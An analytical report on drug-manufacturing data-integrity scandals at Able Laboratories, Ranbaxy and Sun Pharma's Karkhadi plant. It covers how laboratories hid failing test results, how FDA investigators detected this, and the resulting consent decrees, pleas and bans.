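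After several recalls early in 2005, Able notified the FDA and began an internal review, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products* (2005). *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, in the local newspaper Princeton Info, gives more detail from a two-month Star-Ledger investigation. A recently hired chemist found that a bottle of tablets had failed its shelf-life test and took it to Iva Klemick, the quality assurance manager. Klemick and three executives then told the FDA officer in charge that a group of supervisors and chemists had conspired to falsify tests. One of those executives, chief scientific officer Garth Boehm, later received the Form 483. Able's bankruptcy lawyer said the company had reported itself.

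The accounts of a whistleblower and of a self-report therefore probably refer to the same event. The company had recruited the three executives to open a new plant. Shashikant Shah, the vice president who had run quality control since early 2000, had retired in December 2004 but stayed on as a consultant until May.

The date of the disclosure is less certain. In the Princeton Info account, the four spoke to an officer already leading an investigation, so the inspection may have begun by then. The recalls would have given the FDA a reason to visit anyway. Besides the suppositories, Able had recalled batches of the blood pressure drug atenolol for lack of potency (Fox, Spring and Ianacone, 2005, *Life in the Fast Lane*).

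### Why earlier inspections had not found the fraud

The FDA had inspected the plant before. Redica Systems' *Able Laboratories Inc. [South Plainfield / United States of America]*, an index of inspection documents, lists inspection reports from February and August 2004 and February 2005, and a Form 483 from the last visit. In April 2004 the agency had also warned Able about at least 27 failures to report side effects, writing that the violations "may be symptomatic of serious underlying problems", as Fox and colleagues reported.

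Able had nevertheless passed several pre-approval inspections. McDowall explains that the inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate. The analysts had made sure that the printouts were in order, the weights produced the reported results and the notebooks left out the failures, so reading twice as many pages would probably have revealed little more. The 1993 guide's checks on injection times and missing files might have exposed the fraud, but only if an inspector had looked in the CDS.

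A year after the company collapsed, the FDA was still considering its own role in what happened, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA still assessing what went wrong at Able*. The agency later rewrote its programme for pre-approval inspections.

Able's own quality unit had not looked at the electronic records either. In Observation 1, the investigators criticised it for releasing batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails in Empower. In Observation 6, they added that nobody had audited the CDS or verified the injections, processing methods and weights behind the reported results. Able's audit trail recorded the manipulation as it happened but prevented nothing, because nobody responsible for releasing the drugs read it.

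McDowall calls Observation 1 the first citation to require a review of audit trail entries, and many later demands for such reviews trace back to it. In his view, Able was the first case in which the FDA interpreted Part 211's requirement for a second-person review as covering electronic records and their audit trails. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but the investigators did not give this explanation in the observation, which cites no section of the regulations and has a heading about the quality unit's lack of authority to investigate errors. The observation appeared only in a Form 483, so it set an expectation for later inspections but not a binding rule.

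### Recall and bankruptcy

Able stopped all shipments on 19 May 2005 and announced that its chief executive would resign. Its shares fell from $24.63 to $6.26 in a day. On 23 May it suspended manufacturing and recalled its entire product line, which the FDA put at 3,184 batches. Because investigators had found that the laboratory routinely replaced failing results, its passing results were no longer reliable evidence, and the investigators did not have to show that each batch had a hidden failure.

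Sources differ on how many drug approvals the company gave up. The Form 483 mentions at least five withdrawn applications, while Pharmaceutical Business Review reported in May that Able intended to withdraw seven. Both figures may be right, since Able gave commercial reasons for some withdrawals and the form dealt with false data. McDowall writes that Able lost all its product licences, but that fits poorly with what the company was still negotiating in August.

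Able then wanted to revalidate the data behind its approved drugs, have an outside consultant check the work, and resume sales without a full FDA review. According to Able Laboratories' *Form 8-K* (2005), the agency refused and advised the company that the fastest route was to withdraw the applications and resubmit them with new data. Able expected each review to take up to 18 months. It had no products to sell in the meantime, so it decided to sell the business.

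The company filed for bankruptcy on 18 July, as its later filing confirms (Able Laboratories, 2006), not in October as McDowall states. It sold nearly all its assets in December. McDowall identifies the buyer as Sun Pharma.

### The guilty pleas

SEC (2007) announced that Shah and three supervisory chemists, Jose Concepcion, Ashish Macwan and Jyotin Parikh, pleaded guilty on 8 March 2007 to conspiring to distribute adulterated and misbranded drugs. Shah's plea also covered securities fraud. The SEC alleged that he had made $909,000 by selling Able shares while he knew about the hidden results, and he settled that civil case without admitting or denying the allegations.

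The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal information against Concepcion dates the conspiracy from about 1999 to about January 2005. According to the charge, the conspirators aimed to obtain approvals, hide failures that could have led to seizures or recalls, and keep the drugs on the market. Concepcion left the company in January 2005, but the fraud continued. The charge against another laboratory supervisor, in the Department's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, runs to 19 May 2005, the day Able stopped shipping.

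The one act listed against Concepcion is falsifying stability data for propoxyphene with acetaminophen in December 2001. The Form 483 probably describes the same act, though the charge does not name a batch. The form includes a false six-month stability result for that product, in an annual report covering July 2001 to July 2002. The result came from the assay in which the analyst changed the sample weight.

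The case against Patel shows more clearly how orders moved through the laboratory. In mid-2003, Patel supervised the falsification of atenolol assay results on instructions from a person identified only as K.H. Around the end of 2004, Shah told Patel to have dissolution results for extended-release methylphenidate falsified, and Patel passed the order to a chemist. The drug, test and date fit the 18-month lot for which the laboratory never set a retest limit.

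Shah had also directed false notebook entries for an extended-release lithium tablet that FDA approved in April 2003, according to the agency's *Shashikant Shah* (2012). In that case the false data helped put a new product on the market.

It is less clear how high in the company the orders began. The SEC alleged that other people had directed Shah to falsify data, and the plea agreements blamed the company's highest levels, but all six people who had pleaded guilty by August 2007 came from quality control. McDowall now writes that senior management told staff they would lose their jobs if any batch failed, but in his 2007 article he only asked whether managers had threatened anyone. According to Princeton Info, the Star-Ledger found that 19 of the chemists were in the United States on work visas and had to keep their jobs to stay.

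McDowall reports that Shah went to prison for 18 months and that the three chemists who pleaded guilty with him received two years' probation and fines. In April 2012 the FDA debarred all four for five years, barring them from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application. In 2018 the FDA imposed the same ban on a fifth employee, a quality control manager who had first pleaded not guilty and then contested the debarment.

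## Ranbaxy, 2006 to 2014: overwritten data and a consent decree

Able's failing results survived because its CDS kept every version. But at an Indian plant owned by Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest generic drug maker, staff could save a new raw data file over an old one. In January 2014, FDA investigators found that staff had done this repeatedly until the results were acceptable. By then the company had received several warning letters, accepted a consent decree and pleaded guilty to seven felonies, largely over stability testing at two other plants.

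### Dinesh Thakur and the internal report

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's head of research, asked the engineer Dinesh Thakur to find out whether the company's test data were genuine. The World Health Organization had just inspected a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation for Fortune magazine, reports that results from different patients, which should have varied, were identical.

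Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and told them to compare the company's manufacturing data with its claims to regulators. After ten days they had enough for Kumar to write a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. In many countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Russia, the data supporting Ranbaxy's filings for most products did not exist or came from other products or countries. The company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. For its HIV drugs, it had blended ingredients that failed purity tests with good ones until the mixture passed.

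The report was mainly about countries outside the United States. Thakur says a company official told him that Ranbaxy took its greatest liberties where regulation was weakest, though the official disputes this. Eban's account of the American market relies partly on former employees, who said the company presented small development batches to the FDA as much larger ones.

Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious when the blood concentrations for Ranbaxy's version of a diabetes drug perfectly matched those for the brand-name product. Even two batches of one company's drug differ slightly. She later saw the same thing with an acne drug. She repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received it. Such a close match is a good reason to ask for the raw data, though it does not prove that someone invented the numbers.

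In 2007 Thakur filed a confidential lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. According to Eban, his information led to Ranbaxy's long dispute with the FDA. He could describe how the company worked and who knew about it, but the specific false records in the FDA's case came from inspections and, to a surprising extent, from corrections that Ranbaxy itself sent to the agency.

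### Refrigerators and false dates at Paonta Sahib

FDA investigators inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in February 2006. They found hundreds of stability samples waiting in refrigerators to be tested, after staff had removed them from chambers kept at a set temperature and humidity. The logbooks did not identify these samples or explain how long they had been in the refrigerators or why, according to a letter the FDA sent the company in February 2009.

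Cold generally slows the breakdown of a drug. If a laboratory takes out a sample at three months, refrigerates it and tests it at six, the result might still be a fair estimate of its condition at three months. But to rely on that estimate, the laboratory has to know when the sample went into the refrigerator and whether the drug is stable there. Ranbaxy later listed 67 samples that had been refrigerated for between 2 and 201 days, and it had to estimate those times because it had no clear records.

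The FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter in June 2006. In its reply that August, the company corrected the test dates for several drugs, including the antifungal fluconazole and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Its laboratory had done some tests months later than it had reported. It had also done tests due at different intervals on the same day or within a few days. After this admission, Ranbaxy kept submitting the false dates in its annual reports on both drugs.

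In July 2007, Ranbaxy's lawyer sent the FDA an audit, done by the company and a consultant, that found thousands of errors. During the 2006 inspection, Ranbaxy had counted 239 refrigerated samples from studies for US drug applications. The auditors checked the 129 that belonged to continuing studies, and all 171 reports on them had wrong test dates. In 122 instances, the reported result did not match the raw data. In pending applications, the auditors found another 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in test results. They also found 1,676 errors of various kinds in 15 approved applications.

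Many of these errors probably did not hide a failure, since all 129 samples had passed every required test, according to the audit. The United States of America's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) mentions a shortage of staff and equipment for stability testing, so the laboratory may have fallen behind. A backlog would explain late tests, but it would not excuse reporting them as on time. At least one correction did change a pass into a failure. In a pending application for a new drug, Ranbaxy had reported an impurity as within its limit when it was above it. The company withdrew the type of packaging involved but told the FDA that none of its corrections affected its earlier conclusions.

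The corrected reports were not reliable either. Ranbaxy sent the FDA two sets for the same batches of the cholesterol drug simvastatin, one in July 2007 and one in November. According to the July set, samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator. The November set did not mention refrigeration, and some of its dates and results were different. Both sets showed that three people had prepared, checked and approved them, so several signatures did not guarantee that anyone had compared the reports with the original data.

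Investigators found a more direct contradiction in March 2008 at Batamandi, a unit the FDA treated as part of the Paonta Sahib site. Batch records bore the signatures or initials of employees who had supposedly carried out or verified manufacturing steps but were not at the plant on the dates shown. On 16 September the agency issued its *Warning Letter* (2008) on Batamandi and another on Ranbaxy's plant at Dewas, in central India, and put both sites on import alert. At Dewas that year it had mostly found problems with contamination, production records and investigations of failures, rather than false test dates.

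### What the Application Integrity Policy did

In February 2009 the FDA applied its Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib. It had adopted the policy in 1991, after a scandal in which generic drug companies invented data and bribed FDA officials. Under the policy, reviewers ordinarily stop their scientific review of any pending application that contains data from the suspect site until they have assessed whether the data are reliable. The same applies to new applications that use the site's data, although the FDA can make an exception if that is clearly in the interest of public health.

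When the FDA finds that fraudulent data have made an application unreliable, it intends to refuse approval even if the company offers replacement data. The company must submit a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and a senior executive must certify that the new one is accurate. Without this rule, a company could file false data to get an early place in the queue and replace them later. An early place can be valuable because the first generic maker to challenge a patent successfully gets six months without competition from other generics.

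The policy also allowed the FDA to withdraw existing approvals, but it did not automatically take Ranbaxy's drugs off the market. Eban criticises the agency for letting Ranbaxy keep selling many products. In November 2011 the FDA allowed the company to launch the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which brought in $600 million in six months. The agency told Eban it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had.

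### The 2012 consent decree

The government filed its complaint and the consent decree together on 25 January 2012. The complaint contained new allegations about Dewas. It alleged that, in at least five generic drug applications, Ranbaxy had reported stability results on 19 occasions when it had no samples to test. It also alleged that, in at least 15 applications, Ranbaxy had tested samples one to eighteen months later than it reported on 110 occasions. Ranbaxy accepted the decree without admitting or denying any of the allegations.

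The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* called the decree "unprecedented in its scope". The decree barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the US market at its Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants until they complied with CGMP, which is a normal restriction. The decree's data provisions were less common in such settlements, according to Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Consent Decree Includes Strict Requirements For Auditing Drug Applications*.

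The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) gave Ranbaxy thirty days to hire an outside Data Integrity Expert with no other financial or personal ties to the defendants. Because Ranbaxy paid the expert, the decree also protected the expert's independence. The expert had to send audit reports to Ranbaxy and the FDA at the same time and tell the agency about any dispute with the company within fifteen days. The expert could meet the FDA without Ranbaxy present.

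The decree required the expert to start by interviewing current employees who had worked at the plants around the time of the false statements, and to make diligent efforts to interview those who had left. The expert then had to collect data related to what they said and check whether other evidence supported it. Starting with interviews makes sense because a false test date looks like any other date on a report, and someone who worked in the laboratory can say which reports to compare with the raw data. Former employees may also speak more freely than current ones. The expert also had to identify the managers in charge at the time and find out whether they could still influence the data. Ranbaxy had to remove anyone who had knowingly directed or condoned the wrongdoing from positions of authority over FDA matters.

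For future applications, Ranbaxy had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. Its head had to review the audit trails before each submission, certify that the data were accurate and complete, and report any untrue statements to the FDA. The head could also block a submission. Employees who generated or processed the data had to provide certifications too. The decree defined an audit trail as a complete record in a closed system that protects records and raw data, which is broader than a log of changes.

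Ranbaxy also agreed to pay up to $3 million for each untrue statement in a later application, with a limit of $30 million a year. Other violations would cost $15,000 each, plus $15,000 for every day they continued. These amounts are small beside the $600 million from generic Lipitor, so losing a product was probably a stronger deterrent. An untrue statement in a new application would end any claim to the six months of exclusive sales, and Ranbaxy would lose any affected application that the expert had not audited within four years. The decree exempted generic Lipitor from the audits of older applications.

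Another clause, which became important two years later, let the FDA bring any other Ranbaxy plant under the decree without filing a new lawsuit if it found violations there.

### The guilty plea and the $500 million settlement

On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, three under the drug law and four for knowingly making false statements to the FDA. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* puts the criminal fine at $130 million and the forfeiture at $20 million. The company paid another $350 million to settle civil claims. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) described the agreement as the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer at the time.

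The false statements were in annual reports from 2006 and 2007 on four antibiotic products made at Dewas: cefaclor, cefadroxil, amoxicillin, and amoxicillin with clavulanate. The reports gave false dates for stability tests on certain batches. The laboratory had done the tests weeks or months later than reported, and had done some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other when they were due months apart. Ranbaxy USA also acknowledged that samples had sat in a refrigerator for unknown periods and that the FDA had not been told.

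The company admitted selling adulterated batches of three drugs made at Paonta Sahib in 2005 and 2006: the acne drug Sotret, the epilepsy drug gabapentin, and ciprofloxacin. It also acknowledged that the 2006 inspection there had found incomplete test records and an inadequate stability programme. The false-date admissions reported by Corporate Crime Reporter therefore concern Dewas, although the FDA had first documented the practice in detail at Paonta Sahib.

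Ranbaxy had also been slow to report failures. It knew in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed an accelerated stability test, but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. It learned of problems with gabapentin between June and August 2007 but did not begin a recall until October.

Corporate Crime Reporter's list of Ranbaxy's admissions does not include the 19 results without samples or the false filings in other countries. The civil settlement resolved Thakur's lawsuit but established no liability beyond the facts Ranbaxy had admitted in the criminal case. Thakur received about $48.6 million. Eban reports that prosecutors charged no current or former Ranbaxy executives, whereas they had convicted supervisors and chemists at Able.

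### Toansa, January 2014: files saved over other files

Ranbaxy's plant in Toansa, Punjab, made around 70 to 75 percent of the company's active ingredients, according to GaBI Online's *FDA issues Ranbaxy with Form 483 for violations at Toansa plant* (2014). *Indian Labs Deleted Test Results for U.S. Drugs, Documents Show* (Edney and Gokhale, 2014) reports that the FDA inspected the plant from 5 to 11 January 2014 and blocked its products about two weeks later. The visit was unannounced. In an earlier Bloomberg article, Gokhale and Adi Narayan quoted a technician who said the plant had expected an audit in February. Managers had planned to repair broken equipment by then.

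The main finding was that staff retested raw materials, intermediates and finished ingredients that had failed, and did not report the failures. *Do Indian Companies Have a Chronic Data Falsification Problem?* (Gaffney, 2014) quotes the Form 483, which describes "over-writing electronic raw data files for ongoing sample sequences" until the results were acceptable. The investigators found many examples in archived data from about five months, but there was too much data to count them all.

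An analyst can overwrite a result if the chromatography system stores each injection as an ordinary file and allows file names to be reused. Suppose an analyst starts a sequence of twelve 20-minute injections at 9:00. The sixth should start at 10:40 and the seventh at 11:00. The seventh injection fails, so the analyst stops the run, prepares a better solution and injects it at 12:10 under the same file name, which replaces the failing file. When the sequence is finished, the folder holds twelve files numbered one to twelve, and nothing seems to be missing.

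However, the seventh injection now starts 90 minutes after the sixth, when it should start 20 minutes after. If the analyst had let the sequence finish and then replaced the seventh file, the new file would have a later time than the twelfth. An archive can provide even better evidence if it copied the original file before the analyst replaced it, because a reviewer can compare the two versions.

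Neither Gaffney nor The Hindu, which obtained the full form, explains exactly which of these comparisons the investigators made. Dates were probably important, since The Hindu describes several pages of examples in which staff typically overwrote results recorded on an earlier date. In the form, the investigators also criticised the laboratory for not completing records at the time of the work, which The Hindu took to mean backdating.

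The electronic archive, Chemstore, lacked raw data files for standard and sample injections. The investigators cited this as proof that staff could delete files and remove "all evidence of testing". They could have known that a file was missing only if some other trace of the injection remained, perhaps in a sequence list, a logbook or a calculated result. If staff had removed every trace of a test, the archive alone could not have revealed it, so even a full count of the visible cases would have been a minimum.

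The evidence was also less informative than at Able, where the original results had survived. If a file is overwritten and no copy survives, a reviewer may be able to show that someone replaced the first result but cannot recover it. The reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the drug really failed or an air bubble spoiled the injection.

Weak computer control at Toansa was marked on the form as a repeat observation from December 2012, according to extracts in biipharmablog's *Presence of flies in sample storage* (2014). The standalone computer for one gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates vaporised samples, did not adequately prevent unauthorised access or changes to files.

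During the inspection, the investigators asked staff to keep two vials in the laboratory, but when they returned on a later day someone had thrown them away. Nobody could establish what the vials were or check their contents against the sample names in the CDS.

On 23 January the FDA used the decree's extension clause to bar Toansa from making ingredients for US drugs. The order, reproduced in CPhI Online's *FDA Prohibits Ranbaxys Toansa, India Facility from Producing and Distributing Drugs*, also stopped Ranbaxy's New Jersey factory from distributing drugs made with Toansa ingredients. The agency said it might relax the order if a medically necessary drug ran short. Ranbaxy had already suspended shipments to the United States. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Update on Regarding the Import Alert on Ranbaxy’s Toansa Plant* quotes its chief executive, Arun Sawhney, calling the development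 "clearly unacceptable" and promising action after an internal investigation.

The decree had been in force for almost two years, and it listed Toansa among the plants whose applications the Office of Data Reliability had to audit. But those audits were for data submitted to the FDA in applications, so they would not necessarily have covered the routine ingredient tests where the investigators found the retesting.

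### Why European regulators reached a different verdict

European authorities suspended Toansa's manufacturing certificate after the FDA's inspection and then sent their own inspectors. In June 2014 the European Medicines Agency announced that the certificate would be restored. The inspectors had found a number of deficiencies, but the agency said "all available information" had reassured it that these had posed no risk to public health. The plant would remain under close supervision. The FDA kept its ban. *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (Gaffney, 2014) cites a Reuters report that attributed the disagreement to different regulators and legal standards.

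The two decisions are compatible because they concern different questions. The FDA had to decide whether the plant complied with CGMP, and did not need to show that any drug was defective. The European announcement was about whether the deficiencies had endangered patients. The European inspectors also came later, after Ranbaxy had time to correct some of the problems.

The European conclusion needs evidence other than the plant's own passing results, such as independent tests of stored samples, because staff had selected some of those results by retesting. Gaffney does not say what information the European regulators used, so it is hard to judge how strong their reassurance was. The FDA's finding shows that Toansa's records were unreliable, but not how many of its ingredients were defective.

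### Mohali, 2023: backdating under the same decree

Sun Pharma, an Indian company with data problems of its own at its Karkhadi plant, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015 and took over the decree's obligations. The purchase included a plant at Mohali, also in Punjab. A Form 483 that the FDA issued there in December 2012 was mainly about particles in an active ingredient and poor sampling, not altered data. The FDA brought Mohali under the decree in September 2013 and allowed it to resume production in March 2017, according to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

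Investigators returned in August 2022, and their findings led to FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter*, sent on 4 May 2023. The decree had created a reporting system and the post of Chief Data Reliability Officer. Through that system, the plant's officer received a report of two backdating incidents in January 2020. The officer interviewed the accused employees and arranged training, but did not interview several of the quality reviewers or fully investigate whether there had been earlier cases. The officer also did not thoroughly investigate another report of similar backdating.

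On numerous occasions, an employee recorded collecting purified water samples in one building at a time when badge records showed the employee in another. The signatures of absent workers at Batamandi in 2008 had involved the same kind of contradiction. Badge records are useful for this check because the door system creates them separately from the laboratory's paperwork, although they can mislead if employees share badges or follow one another through doors.

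The letter also criticised Mohali's production of ranolazine, a heart drug. Between January 2020 and July 2022 the plant opened 25 investigations into out-of-specification dissolution results and rejected 17 batches. Rejecting them was correct, but the FDA objected that the plant had continued production without showing that its process could reliably make tablets that passed.

The agency ordered Sun to hire an independent expert to watch the manufacture and testing of all Mohali drugs intended for the United States. For at least twelve months, Sun could not release a batch to that market until the expert had examined the batch's raw data and certified the batch. The expert also had to review three years of out-of-specification results and determine whether the plant had conclusive evidence of laboratory error each time it invalidated one.

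## Sun Pharma's Karkhadi plant, 2013: trial injections and 5,301 deleted chromatograms

Seven weeks before the Toansa inspection, FDA investigators visited a plant in Karkhadi, Gujarat, owned by Sun Pharma, which later bought Ranbaxy. The plant made cephalosporins, a class of antibiotics. Its laboratory frequently made trial injections, unofficial injections of a real batch sample that showed the analyst the result before the official test. The analysts deleted the files they did not want, rather than saving new files over them as Toansa's staff did, and the investigators could still read some of the deleted files.

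The FDA inspected the plant from 13 to 16 November 2013 and put it on import alert the following March. Sun said the alert was unlikely to affect its revenue or cause shortages in the United States, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sun down on latest Indian US FDA import alert* (2014). On 7 May, the FDA sent a warning letter, which BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* (2014) reproduces.

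### One batch on 26 and 27 August 2011

The clearest example in the letter comes from a stability study. After 12 months in storage, a batch was due for a test of related substances (impurities such as breakdown products of the drug). On 26 August 2011 an employee ran an HPLC sequence and later deleted its raw data files, which included several results over the limit for unknown impurities. On 27 August the laboratory analysed the batch for unknown impurities and reported that it was within specification.

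The names of the injections connected the two days, because staff had labelled the trial injections with the last three digits of the batch numbers. An analyst who tests several batches in one run needs a label like this to match each result to its batch. A three-digit number could match a batch by chance, but the senior quality control officer confirmed that these were batch samples. Without the names and that confirmation, Sun could have said that the deleted files were only checks of the instrument.

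An analyst who sees a failure in a trial injection can change something before the official test, for example by preparing a new solution or adjusting the integration. The official record then shows only one test, which passed. At Barr, a reviewer could at least find the failing result in the batch's file and argue about it.

The FDA did not say what changed overnight at Karkhadi. The first result may have been wrong, because dirty glassware or residue from an earlier injection can produce an unknown peak. But nobody investigated it at the time, and the laboratory had no documented reason to prefer the second result.

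In another stability test, the laboratory tested a batch sample six times and then deleted the data. A bad batch tested six times has a good chance of passing at least once.

Edney and Gokhale, who obtained the Form 483 for Bloomberg, write that the passing result of 27 August cleared the batch for shipping. That seems unlikely for a 12-month stability test, because a firm would normally have decided whether to release the batch long before. A failure hidden at that stage is more likely to be a reason for a recall or a shorter shelf life.

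They also report that the missing results were in an obscure "default" folder in Empower, the same software that Able had used. Able's analysts could not get rid of their failing results, whereas FDA computer forensics experts had to find the deleted ones at Karkhadi. A spokesman for Waters, which makes Empower, told Bloomberg that compliant chromatography software has controls to prevent deletion. The two laboratories therefore probably differed in how they had set up the software and what they allowed users to do.

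### How the software hid a deleted file

The laboratory's gas chromatographs used a different program, GC Solutions, which named the raw data files in each folder with sequential numbers. When someone deleted a file or moved it out of the folder, the program gave that file's name to the next one saved there. It kept no audit trail of deletions.

Suppose a material may contain at most 0.50 percent of an impurity, and an analyst makes these injections:

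| Created | File name | Injection | Impurity | Still in the folder at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 001 | Blank | – | Yes |
| 9:15 | 002 | Standard | – | Yes |
| 9:30 | 003 | Batch A | 0.31% | Yes |
| 9:45 | 004 | Batch B | 0.68% | No |
| 10:50 | 004 | Batch B, new solution | 0.44% | Yes |
| 11:05 | 005 | Standard | – | Yes |

The analyst deletes the failing file soon after 10:00 and injects a new solution at 10:50. The program gives the new file the deleted file's number, so the folder ends up with five files, numbered 001 to 005, without the analyst renaming anything. A reviewer who checks them against a worksheet listing five injections will find them all.

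As at Toansa, the creation times are the easiest trace to check. The second file numbered 004 starts 80 minutes after file 003, while the other injections are 15 minutes apart. An instrument fault could explain that delay, so it is only a reason to ask questions.

The deleted file is better evidence. On an ordinary computer, deleting a file usually removes it from the folder's index but leaves its contents on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so a specialist may be able to recover the first 004 and compare it with the second. If the analyst had only removed a spare copy, the two would contain the same data. At Karkhadi, the investigators found many deleted files that had the same names as official ones but different creation times and data.

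A server copy of the first file would also reveal the replacement, but Karkhadi's archive was a poor safeguard. Each analyst transferred files to the central server by hand, and the procedure did not explain how to verify the transfer, so an analyst could leave out the failing file. The laboratory also kept raw data in several folders on its hard drives and had no written procedure for managing them, so an analyst could hide a file by moving it.

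In one case, a batch of recovered raw material passed a test on 11 February 2012. The analyst ran another sequence the next day and later deleted the files. During the inspection, staff calculated the results at the investigators' request and found that the samples exceeded an impurity limit. Gaffney writes in *FDA Warning Letter to Sun Pharma Finds Trash Bags of Data* (2014) that the staff ran the tests again, but the FDA described only calculations. A new test would have measured the material 21 months later, while the calculations showed what the analyst could have seen in 2012.

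This run came after the passing test, so it was not a trial injection in the usual sense. The FDA did not say why the laboratory tested the material again, and wrote only that the laboratory "appears" to have treated the failing data as unofficial.

### What the 5,301 deleted chromatograms show

The investigators found 5,301 deleted chromatograms on one computer that controlled two HPLC instruments. Many were trial injections of batches, but blanks and standards also produce chromatograms, so the total does not equal the number of failed batches or tests. If a typical sequence had 20 injections, the deleted chromatograms would come from about 265 sequences. The FDA did not report the period over which they were deleted or how many chromatograms the laboratory kept, so the share it deleted cannot be calculated.

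Sun's own investigation found 47 apparent trial injections of samples with out-of-specification (OOS) results. Some of the batches had gone to the US market. The FDA did not say that the 47 injections and the 5,301 deleted chromatograms covered the same files, so dividing one number by the other would not give a failure rate.

The 47 may also be an undercount. To find the failing samples, Sun had to separate samples from blanks, standards and suitability runs, and it did not tell the FDA what criteria it used. At Wockhardt, another Indian drug maker, analysts appeared to have disguised trial injections by labelling them as standards, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. If anyone did the same at Karkhadi, a review that relied on the labels would have missed those samples.

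It is not clear how many defective drugs reached patients. Edney and Gokhale report that in 2014 a US subsidiary of Sun recalled 450,000 bottles of the antibiotic cephalexin because Sun had not made the active ingredient under good manufacturing practice. They could not establish whether the ingredient came from Karkhadi.

### Torn records in waste bags

The investigators also found about ten waste bags of torn or partly destroyed manufacturing records. One record was a calibration check for a balance. An employee said he had used the wrong weights, calibrated the balance again, filled in a new form and thrown away the old one. His account may be true, but he should have kept the first form with a note explaining the mistake. Staff had also discarded original calibration records for other balances.

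The bags also contained six torn forms for extending the deadlines of corrective actions. The investigators found official versions of only three, and the firm could not produce official records of the corrective actions described in the other three. There were also five completed maintenance forms in the bags, which an employee said he had torn up by mistake.

These documents were less directly related to the batch results than the chromatograms were, but some still affected the reliability of the tests. An inaccurate balance would give wrong sample weights, and therefore wrong assay results, without leaving anything unusual in the chromatography software.

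### Why the FDA rejected Sun's response

Sun retested samples from the batches with failing trial injections. The FDA objected that retesting did not explain the original failures or justify Sun's decision to invalidate them and accept the passing retests. FDA guidance, like the Barr ruling, required an investigation of any out-of-specification (OOS) result.

The retests still had some value as evidence. Breakdown products usually build up with age, so if an old sample passes an impurity test that it failed two years earlier, the first result may well have been wrong. But the FDA had just found that this laboratory deleted results it did not like. If a laboratory error did cause the first result, it could have affected other batches too, which is another reason to look for the cause.

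The FDA also said Sun had not adequately examined why its analysts hid or deleted the runs. Sun had not provided its procedures for the trial and unofficial runs or identified any impurity standards it used. Its investigation of the waste bags mainly covered the documents listed on the Form 483, so it did not establish what else staff had destroyed.

Sun promised to improve the gas chromatography data system and train its staff, and the FDA asked for evidence that the changes worked. The agency wrote that the laboratory had lacked controls against manipulation until at least September 2013. Since the stability example dates from August 2011, the practice had probably continued for at least two years.

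The FDA told Sun to list all batches shipped to the United States that had relied on missing, inaccurate or unreliable records. It also warned that it might withhold approval of new applications naming the plant. In June 2026 the plant was still on the FDA's import alert, more than twelve years after the agency added it. That does not necessarily mean the problems continued, because a firm that no longer needs a plant for the US market has little reason to ask for its removal.

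### The nine tasks for an outside consultant

The FDA strongly recommended that Sun hire an outside auditor with experience in detecting data integrity problems. It set out nine tasks for the consultant:

1. Identify the periods in which Sun's facilities reported inaccurate data.
2. Interview current employees who worked there before, during or immediately after those periods, to find out which activities, systems, procedures and management behaviour may have contributed.
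3. Identify former employees who left before, during or after those periods, and make diligent efforts to interview them.
4. Check whether other evidence supports the interviews, and whether the problem involved other facilities.
5. Use organisation charts and written procedures to identify the managers in place at the time, and determine how far top and middle management took part in the manipulation or knew about it.
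6. Determine whether any of those managers can still influence the data.
7. Extend the internal review to any other facilities involved or affected.
8. Explain, with examples, how to tell which HPLC and gas chromatography files come from batches, standards or suitability samples, and describe how the laboratory prepared suitability samples and handled product samples.
9. Compare the data in approved drug applications with the actual results, methods and test conditions, explain the impact of any discrepancies, and provide a plan to correct the problems.

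The first six tasks closely resemble the investigation in Ranbaxy's 2012 consent decree. But Sun's letter only made a recommendation and had no comparable rules about the consultant's financial ties or private access to the FDA.

The seventh task made sense for a company with many plants. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) describes an inspection of another Sun plant, at Dadra, where users of six generic accounts could change sample weights without being identified.

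The eighth task addresses the weakness in Sun's count of 47. For an impurity test, a laboratory may prepare a suitability sample by adding known impurities to the drug, to check that the method can separate them. The sample's chromatogram can look like that of a failing batch. A firm could therefore describe a deleted failure as a suitability sample, and the file name alone might not disprove it. The preparation procedure should specify which impurities to add and how much of each, so a large unknown peak would need another explanation. Because some test injections are legitimate, the consultant could not count every unofficial file as a violation.

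The ninth task extends the review to data the FDA had already relied on. Able had sent the agency selected results, so manipulation in a laboratory's files was also a reason to check its drug applications.

### How common were hidden test results?

Edney and Gokhale reviewed inspection documents and warning letters in December 2014. They report that at least twelve drug companies with Indian plants banned from the US market since 2013 were accused of failing to report test data. They also write that similar practices had occurred at dozens of other companies' Indian plants, including some that the FDA had not banned.

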